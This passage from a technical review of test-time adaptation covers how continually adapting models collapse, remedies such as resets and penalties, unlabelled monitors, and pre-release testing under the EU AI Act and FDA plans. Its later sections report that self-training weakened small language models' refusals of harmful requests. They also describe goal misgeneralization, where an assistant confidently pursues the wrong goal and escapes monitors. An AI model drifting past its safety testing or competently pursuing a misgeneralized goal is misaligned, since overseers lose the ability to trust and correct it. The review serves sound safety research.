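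ETA's results are the most worrying for a developer. On the shorter test, it beat every method except RDumb and showed no sign of trouble, but on the medium version of CCC it ended up far worse than no adaptation. BN adaptation, which carries nothing forward between batches, beat the unadapted model at every level of CCC.

Three years later, Sójka and colleagues found similar failures in newer methods. They tested four teacher-student methods on five long image streams, with batch sizes of 10 and 64. In 21 of the 40 combinations, accuracy was at least one point below the unadapted model's. Even a long test can give misleading results. A version of CoTTA with a slower-moving teacher did very well over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, but by 100 repetitions it had fallen well behind a version whose teacher never changed.

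### Remedies and their costs

Resetting limits how long errors can build up. In the RDumb experiments, ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, so a model lost little by starting again. Resetting too often lowers accuracy. On the images that Press and colleagues used to choose the reset interval, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps and 46.7% with one every 1,000. The MEMO paper shows a larger effect for Tent, whose ImageNet-C score with ResNet-50 was 64.7 with a reset after every batch and 54.4 without (lower is better). Resetting also doesn't guarantee an improvement over the unadapted model. On the hard version of CCC, RDumb scored 8.0% with a Swin vision transformer, while the same transformer scored 9.3% without adaptation.

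Zhang and colleagues suggested two other remedies for MEMO's collapse: updating only a few parameters, such as those in BN layers, and keeping the model close to its original state. Tent already updates only the scale and shift parameters of normalisation layers, but it still collapsed on CCC. Which parameters are best to update also depends on the network. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that updating BN parameters worked best for convolutional networks, while updating all parameters worked best for vision transformers. But when Zhang and colleagues used Tent to update all of RVT\*-small's parameters, its ImageNet-C score improved from 49.4 to 44.7 while its error on ImageNet-R rose from 52.3% to 74.1%.

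Staying near the original weights is more effective. EATA adds a penalty to ETA for moving away from those weights, and on the medium version of CCC it scored 35.4% to ETA's 1.1%. The penalty also slows useful adaptation, which lowered EATA's score on the shorter test by two points. With a vision transformer, however, EATA scored 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, and a stronger penalty did not fix the problem.

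The usual filter for skipping unreliable inputs keeps the predictions with the lowest entropy, so it relies on the model's confidence just when that confidence may be misleading. ETA used such a filter and still collapsed. Performance also depends on the filter's threshold. With the loosest one that Press and colleagues tried, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance on CCC, even with its penalty.

Sójka and colleagues propose freezing the teacher, so that the student's errors can't corrupt the labels it learns from. This reduced failures from 21 to three, but a frozen teacher also limits a student that is adapting well. With batches of 64, freezing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy on 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 35.4%, although it raised accuracy on CCC from 8.3% to 26.3%.

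These remedies make long-run adaptation workable in many cases. In the 2026 tests with batches of 64, RDumb averaged 53.3% across the five streams, EATA 50.5% and SAR, another method designed for stability, 49.6%. The unadapted model averaged 36.4% and Tent 17.4%. But three of the five streams consist of artificially corrupted images, where adaptation tends to do best. On DomainNet-126, where a model trained on photographs must recognise objects in other styles of image, the unadapted model scored 54.7%. With batches of 10, EATA, SAR and RDumb all scored lower, as did MEMO.

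### Choosing settings without labels

An adaptation method has settings, such as the size of each update, and small mistakes in choosing them can greatly reduce accuracy. When Sójka and colleagues multiplied CoTTA's learning rate by ten, its accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C images fell from 52.8% to 4.1%. Developers normally choose such settings by checking accuracy on labelled data, but a deployed model has no labels for the data it is adapting to.

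*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that studies frequently tune their methods on the test data itself, which users cannot do. When *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) chose the settings without test labels, some recent methods did worse than older ones. Only one method was robust to the choice of settings, and it reset the model at every step. Strategies for choosing settings worked consistently only if they used some supervision, either a few labelled test examples or the pretraining data. Published gains may therefore overstate what a hospital, for example, would get from the same method.

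Some benchmarks are now more careful about how they choose settings. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models for recordings of brain activity, fixes the settings in advance because tuning them for each dataset would leak information about the withheld labels. According to *BoTTA* (2025), *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods and found three weaknesses: sensitivity to settings, dependence on the starting model, and limited robustness across types of shift. *BoTTA* also cites speed tests in which two relatively simple methods, BN adaptation and SHOT, beat more complex ones when the model had to keep up with incoming data.

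### Stronger fixed models

A developer can get many of the same gains before release. One way is heavy augmentation, or training a network on strongly altered copies of its images. In the MEMO paper, a ResNet-50 trained with two such techniques, DeepAugment and AugMix, scored 53.6 on ImageNet-C (lower is better) without adapting, slightly better than an ordinary ResNet-50 with Tent and far better than one with MEMO. Pretraining on more data can help even more. Training on billions of Instagram images cut ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-A from 90.0% to 54.9%, whereas MEMO cut the ordinary version's error by only 5.7 points.

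Switching to a different network may also be enough without adaptation. On the medium version of CCC, an unadapted vision transformer scored 42.0%, while a ResNet-50 adapted with RDumb scored 38.9%. In tumour detection, the best fixed classifier built on Phikon scored 97.3%, compared with 88.6% for BN adaptation on the 2021 network, though the Phikon classifier had the help of outside data.

These comparisons don't rule out adaptation, because a developer can adapt a strong model too. Tent improved the heavily augmented ResNet-50's score from 53.6 to 43.5, and RDumb raised the vision transformer from 42.0% to 50.2%. Fixed remedies also help on some tests and not others. Training with moment exchange and CutMix, two augmentation techniques, improved ResNet-50 only slightly on ImageNet-C and made it slightly worse on ImageNet-R. The comparisons do show that an adaptive method should have to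 beat the best fixed model available, not just the network it started from.

Even plain ERM can be hard to beat. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many methods for handling new domains in DomainBed, their 2021 benchmark suite, and found that well-tuned ERM was competitive with the best of them on average. DomainBed included ARM-CML, the version of ARM that summarises a batch in a context vector, and Zhang describes ARM-CML's results on most of the datasets as "middling".

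Zhang's explanation is that the labelling rule in most of these datasets stays much the same across domains, so knowing the domain adds little. The datasets also have only three to six domains each, while Zhang's own tests had tens or hundreds from which a model could learn to adapt. The exception, a toy problem with coloured digits, fits this explanation because knowing the domain can help a model decide how to use colour. On that problem, ARM-CML beat ERM and all the earlier methods. These results support adaptation for problems where knowing the domain helps, but not as a default.

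Zhang doubts that any single method suits every shift. He advises practitioners to use what they know about the problem and, where they can, to find a way around the shift. In two of the thesis's robotics projects, researchers found a way around it. In one, a learned model of a robot's movements became less accurate the further ahead it predicted, so they used it only for short predictions. In the other, a robot learned to make coffee from videos of a person doing it. Software translated the human images into robot images but introduced errors, such as a gripper in the wrong place, so the researchers added human feedback during learning. The robot then succeeded in eight of ten attempts.

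## Where the two positions part and what this means for AI safety

AI safety researchers were writing about distribution shift several years before Zhang's thesis. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, argues that a model on unfamiliar data should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that learned on factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. Another is a medical classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody checks it.

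The agenda also criticises methods that assume covariate shift, where only the inputs change. Nobody can test that assumption without labels, so a system that relies on it may fail silently. The criticism applies to most test-time adaptation methods, which target the same kind of shift.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, put more weight on rare, extreme events. (One of them, Jacob Steinhardt, sat on Zhang's thesis committee.) They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual prices and then to one another, wiping out about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They argue that models will need to adapt to a changing world because developers cannot anticipate everything in training. But they also ask for calibrated models, because the people who supervise a system need to know when to overrule it.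 An adaptation method that works by raising confidence can help a model adapt but make it less calibrated.

### Noticing failure without labels

A developer who lets a model adapt needs to know when the adaptation is going wrong, usually without labels to check against. The model's confidence is a poor substitute for labels when the method minimises entropy, because the method raises confidence whether or not accuracy improves. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on small photos with one constant type of noise. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, tripled over the run.

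Subtracting a fixed amount from the confidence would not solve this, because confidence can be either higher or lower than accuracy. *MIRA* (2026) reports that on foggy ImageNet photos, Tent left confidence above accuracy for the network ResNet-34 and below it for EfficientNet-B0.

Confidence can also look more useful in tests than it is. In Sukumar and Thayasiyam's CLIP experiments, entropy ranked a correct view above an incorrect one 79% of the time over all images, but it did no better than chance on the correctable errors.

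An alarm based on entropy has the same faults. SAR, one of the methods designed for stability, restores an earlier copy of the model when average entropy drops below 0.2. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, found that SAR's accuracy fell to 13.9% on elastically distorted images without triggering a reset. On a longer run through 15 corruptions, SAR reset about 9,000 times, each time to a copy that was already damaged.

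Their replacement stores one image for each class and periodically has the current model classify them all again. If more than a quarter end up in a single class, it restores the original model, regardless of how confident the incoming predictions are. With this detector, SAR reset three times per run and its accuracy rose from 21.6% to 38.5%. RDumb, which resets on a schedule, reached 28.6% with eleven resets. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a method that also resets only when it detects a risk of collapse. It favours resetting the layers nearest the output so that the model loses less of what it has learned.

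Other methods try to prevent collapse through the training objective. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes SHOT as lowering the entropy of each prediction while raising the entropy of the batch's average prediction, which penalises giving every image the same answer. This makes sense only if the batch contains a mix of classes. All of these checks are designed to detect collapse, so a model that mistook some tumours for healthy tissue and an equal amount of healthy tissue for tumours would pass them.

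Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) target the error rate directly in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*. Their monitor flags uncertain predictions and uses the number of flags to put a lower bound on the number of errors. Suppose it falsely flagged 10 of every 100 labelled images before release and now flags 40 of 100 images in use. The number of errors is 40, minus the false flags, plus the errors the monitor missed. The model has therefore made at least 30 errors, as long as the false flags exceed the missed errors by no more than 10. An alarm goes off when the lower bound on the average error since release exceeds the error before release by more than a chosen tolerance.

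Tent makes every prediction more confident, so a fixed cut-off for "uncertain" would soon stop working. After each update, Schirmer and colleagues therefore run the adapted model on 1,000 stored, labelled images and choose a new cut-off that best separates its mistakes from its correct answers. This method only needs confidence to be generally lower for wrong answers than for right ones, even if it no longer matches accuracy.

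The monitor did well in most of Schirmer and colleagues' tests. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet photos or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. Under severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. It also raised one soon after they made Tent collapse by setting its learning rate far too high. The stored images probably helped a lot in that case, since a collapsed model gets those wrong too. But for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, the bound was too loose and the alarm failed under severe shift. They got a tighter bound for these methods by replacing confidence with the distance between an image's internal representation and the nearest class's reference point.

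Developers have three reasons to be careful with the monitor. First, they can check the condition on F only with labels from the new domain, although it held in nearly all the experiments. Second, the statistical guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm, to 20% in these tests, but doesn't ensure that a real failure will trigger an alarm. Third, the average error rate since release responds slowly to sudden failure. Suppose a model errs on 20% of inputs for 1,000 batches and then on 60%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the average crosses the threshold about 143 batches later, even if the monitor has every label.

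Nam and colleagues propose a way to correct the model's confidence estimates. Their method slightly alters an image's style inside the network, by changing the average and spread of activations in the early layers, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. This reduced calibration error by 13 percentage points on average compared with conventional corrections. The method assumes that the network can separate style from content. A collapsed model gives every variant the same answer and so looks perfectly reliable, so the method adds a term that lowers confidence in that case.

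A deployer can detect some failures without labels, and collapse is easier to detect than most. But each way of doing this relies on an assumption in place of labels, and a small labelled sample from the new domain is still the most direct way to check that assumption.

### Whether a test before release still applies

A developer can test a fixed model g(x; θ₀) on a sample of inputs to estimate how well it will do on similar inputs later. This also works for MEMO, which returns to the released parameters before adapting to each image. MEMO's output is g(x; h(θ₀, x)), where h is the adaptation step, so the developer can test the model and the adaptation step together as one fixed program.

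A continual method first updates its parameters to θₜ = h(θₜ₋₁, xₜ) and then predicts with g(xₜ; θₜ), so each prediction depends on all the earlier inputs and their order. A test run therefore covers only one possible input history, however many images it contains.

Experiments by Hwang and colleagues show how much the history can matter. They adapted models to one image at a time through 15 types of corruption, with 50,000 images of each. In some runs they restored the original model at the start of each corruption, which they call episodic, although MEMO resets far more often. The other runs had no scheduled resets. The images arrived either shuffled or sorted by class. Their own method, OriTTA, pulls the network's internal representations towards target points fixed before release and uses the reset detector described above. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

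| Network | Method | Restored, shuffled | Restored, sorted | Continual, shuffled | Continual, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Tent | 24.1 | 24.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | EATA | 38.2 | 30.8 | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| ResNet-50 | SAR | 35.9 | 35.9 | 12.7 | 21.6 |
| ResNet-50 | OriTTA | 49.6 | 49.0 | 40.8 | 42.0 |
| Vision transformer | Tent | 51.0 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 48.9 |
| Vision transformer | EATA | 62.2 | 45.6 | 59.9 | 9.1 |
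| Vision transformer | SAR | 57.8 | 44.6 | 59.2 | 50.4 |
| Vision transformer | OriTTA | 65.6 | 66.2 | 62.9 | 62.0 |

The most instructive case is the vision transformer with EATA, which scores 59.9% without resets on shuffled images but only 9.1% on the same images sorted by class. A developer who tested only the shuffled order would have thought it safe to run without resets. Sorted streams are plausible in deployment, since a camera trap may photograph one herd for an hour.

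Changing only the order of the images can change the outcome. Hwang and colleagues ran three recent methods on foggy images 100 times each, with a new random order and a fresh copy of the model every time. Accuracy fell below 5% in 33 runs for the most stable method and in 62 and 66 for the other two. A developer who tested the most stable method three times would have about a 30% chance of seeing no collapse. OriTTA never collapsed in these runs, but the OriTTA paper tests the method only on artificial corruptions.

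Resetting is not always the right policy. With the new detector, SAR scored higher in the continual runs (38.5%) than when restored at every corruption (35.9%), because what it learned from one corruption helped with the next. But if a model adapts without resets, its developer has to test many input histories and report how often the model fails, as well as its average accuracy. Those histories should include unfavourable ones, because whoever supplies the inputs can also influence an adapting model.

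Regulators have mostly responded to this problem by asking developers to specify changes in advance. Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale and another after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs feeding back into the system's later inputs. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

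The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical software. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and validate them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that conform to it without a new submission.

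MEMO's kind of adaptation seems to fit both schemes, since the procedure never changes. Continual adaptation fits less easily. A provider can document the update rule, the limits on it and the conditions for a reset, but not the parameters the model will reach. Validating each update would also require labels the provider doesn't have.

### Language models that learn from their own answers

Language models can adapt in several ways, and the argument applies differently to each. In-context learning, which ICRM also uses, leaves the weights unchanged, and the model starts afresh with each new context. The weights tested for safety before release are therefore the same ones used afterwards, although no test can cover every prompt.

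Test-time training does change the weights, using the questions the model has to answer. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, the model answers each question many times, and the most frequent answer becomes the provisional label. Attempts that match the label earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, so the update, like MEMO's, makes the most likely answer even more likely.

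Test-time reinforcement learning often improves accuracy. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on questions from a mathematics competition, with 64 votes per question. Accuracy rose from 24.0% to 37.7% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 22.0% to 31.5% for a Llama model with 3 billion.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons the majority can be wrong. The answer the model gives most often may be wrong, or a small sample of votes may misrepresent which answer that is. Taking more votes reduces only the sampling error. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The right answer wins the majority about 32% of the time with five attempts per vote, but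 only about 5% of the time with 65.

Once a model settles on an answer during training, that answer rarely changes. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and the answer did not change on any of them. On hard questions, the answer a model settles on is often wrong.

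Chance in the first few rounds of voting can settle which answer wins. In the simplest version of their theory, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the runner-up wins with probability

P = Φᶜ(gap / (σ√η)).

Here "gap" is the leader's initial advantage in score, η is the step size, σ measures the noise in the votes, and Φᶜ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. If the two answers start with equal scores, each wins half the time. If the gap is half of σ√η, the runner-up wins about 31% of the time. In a real network the answers share parameters, so updating one also changes the others, and the theory needs a correction for this.

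With that correction, forecasts made before training predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. This is mildly good news for testing before release, since some of the changes in a learning model are predictable. But the forecast requires the questions in advance, and its formula predicts which answer will win without accounting for whether that answer is correct.

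Khattar and colleagues also measured how often each model complied with harmful requests written to get past its refusals. Training on mathematics alone changed this rate little in 14 of 15 comparisons, and in the other it fell from 35% to 5%. But when they added 50 harmless instruction-following prompts to the mathematics questions, compliance with harmful requests rose in all three models they report. They attribute the rise to training that rewarded following instructions in general. When the added prompts were themselves harmful, training mostly strengthened whichever response was already dominant, usually refusal, and made the models somewhat worse at mathematics.

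These models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading systems. Still, the result with harmless prompts is the clearest evidence here that a safety test can go out of date without anyone intending harm. If a developer had measured refusals before release and then let the model learn from ordinary requests, the measurement would no longer have been accurate.

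Entropy-based adaptation may also not carry over directly to models that answer questions about images. An image classifier repeatedly assigns images to the same classes, so what it learns about dogs from one photo can help with the next. In multiple-choice questions, however, the letter A labels a different answer each time. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) makes this point and finds that the confidence of one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, only weakly predicts whether its answer is right.

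### Accurate predictions and wrong goals

Zhang's experiments measure whether a model predicts the right digit, species or diagnosis. Much work on distribution shift and safety is similarly limited in scope. For example, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) matches particular causes of shift with problems of security, fairness, trustworthiness and access to AI research.

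A system that acts can also fail by keeping all its skills in a new setting but using them for the wrong purpose, because the goal it learned matched the intended one only in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar failure, which they call "competent errors", and give the example of a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination.

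Lowering entropy makes the assistant more certain of the wrong destination without correcting the error. Rewording the request may not expose the error, since the assistant could choose the same wrong city every time. A monitor that detects uncertainty would have little to flag.

ARM requires inputs that carry information about the right answers, so more unlabelled data may not help if it lacks that information. Suppose an assistant always booked the cheapest flight in training, and that was also the flight the user wanted. Its training is consistent with two goals, saving money and pleasing the user. A new user's unlabelled requests may show where and when that person travels, but not which goal the developer intended.

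ARM could learn to make that distinction if its training domains included users with different goals, and labels that recorded those goals. The information about the goal would then come from the labels, and the developer would have to foresee the ambiguity before release.
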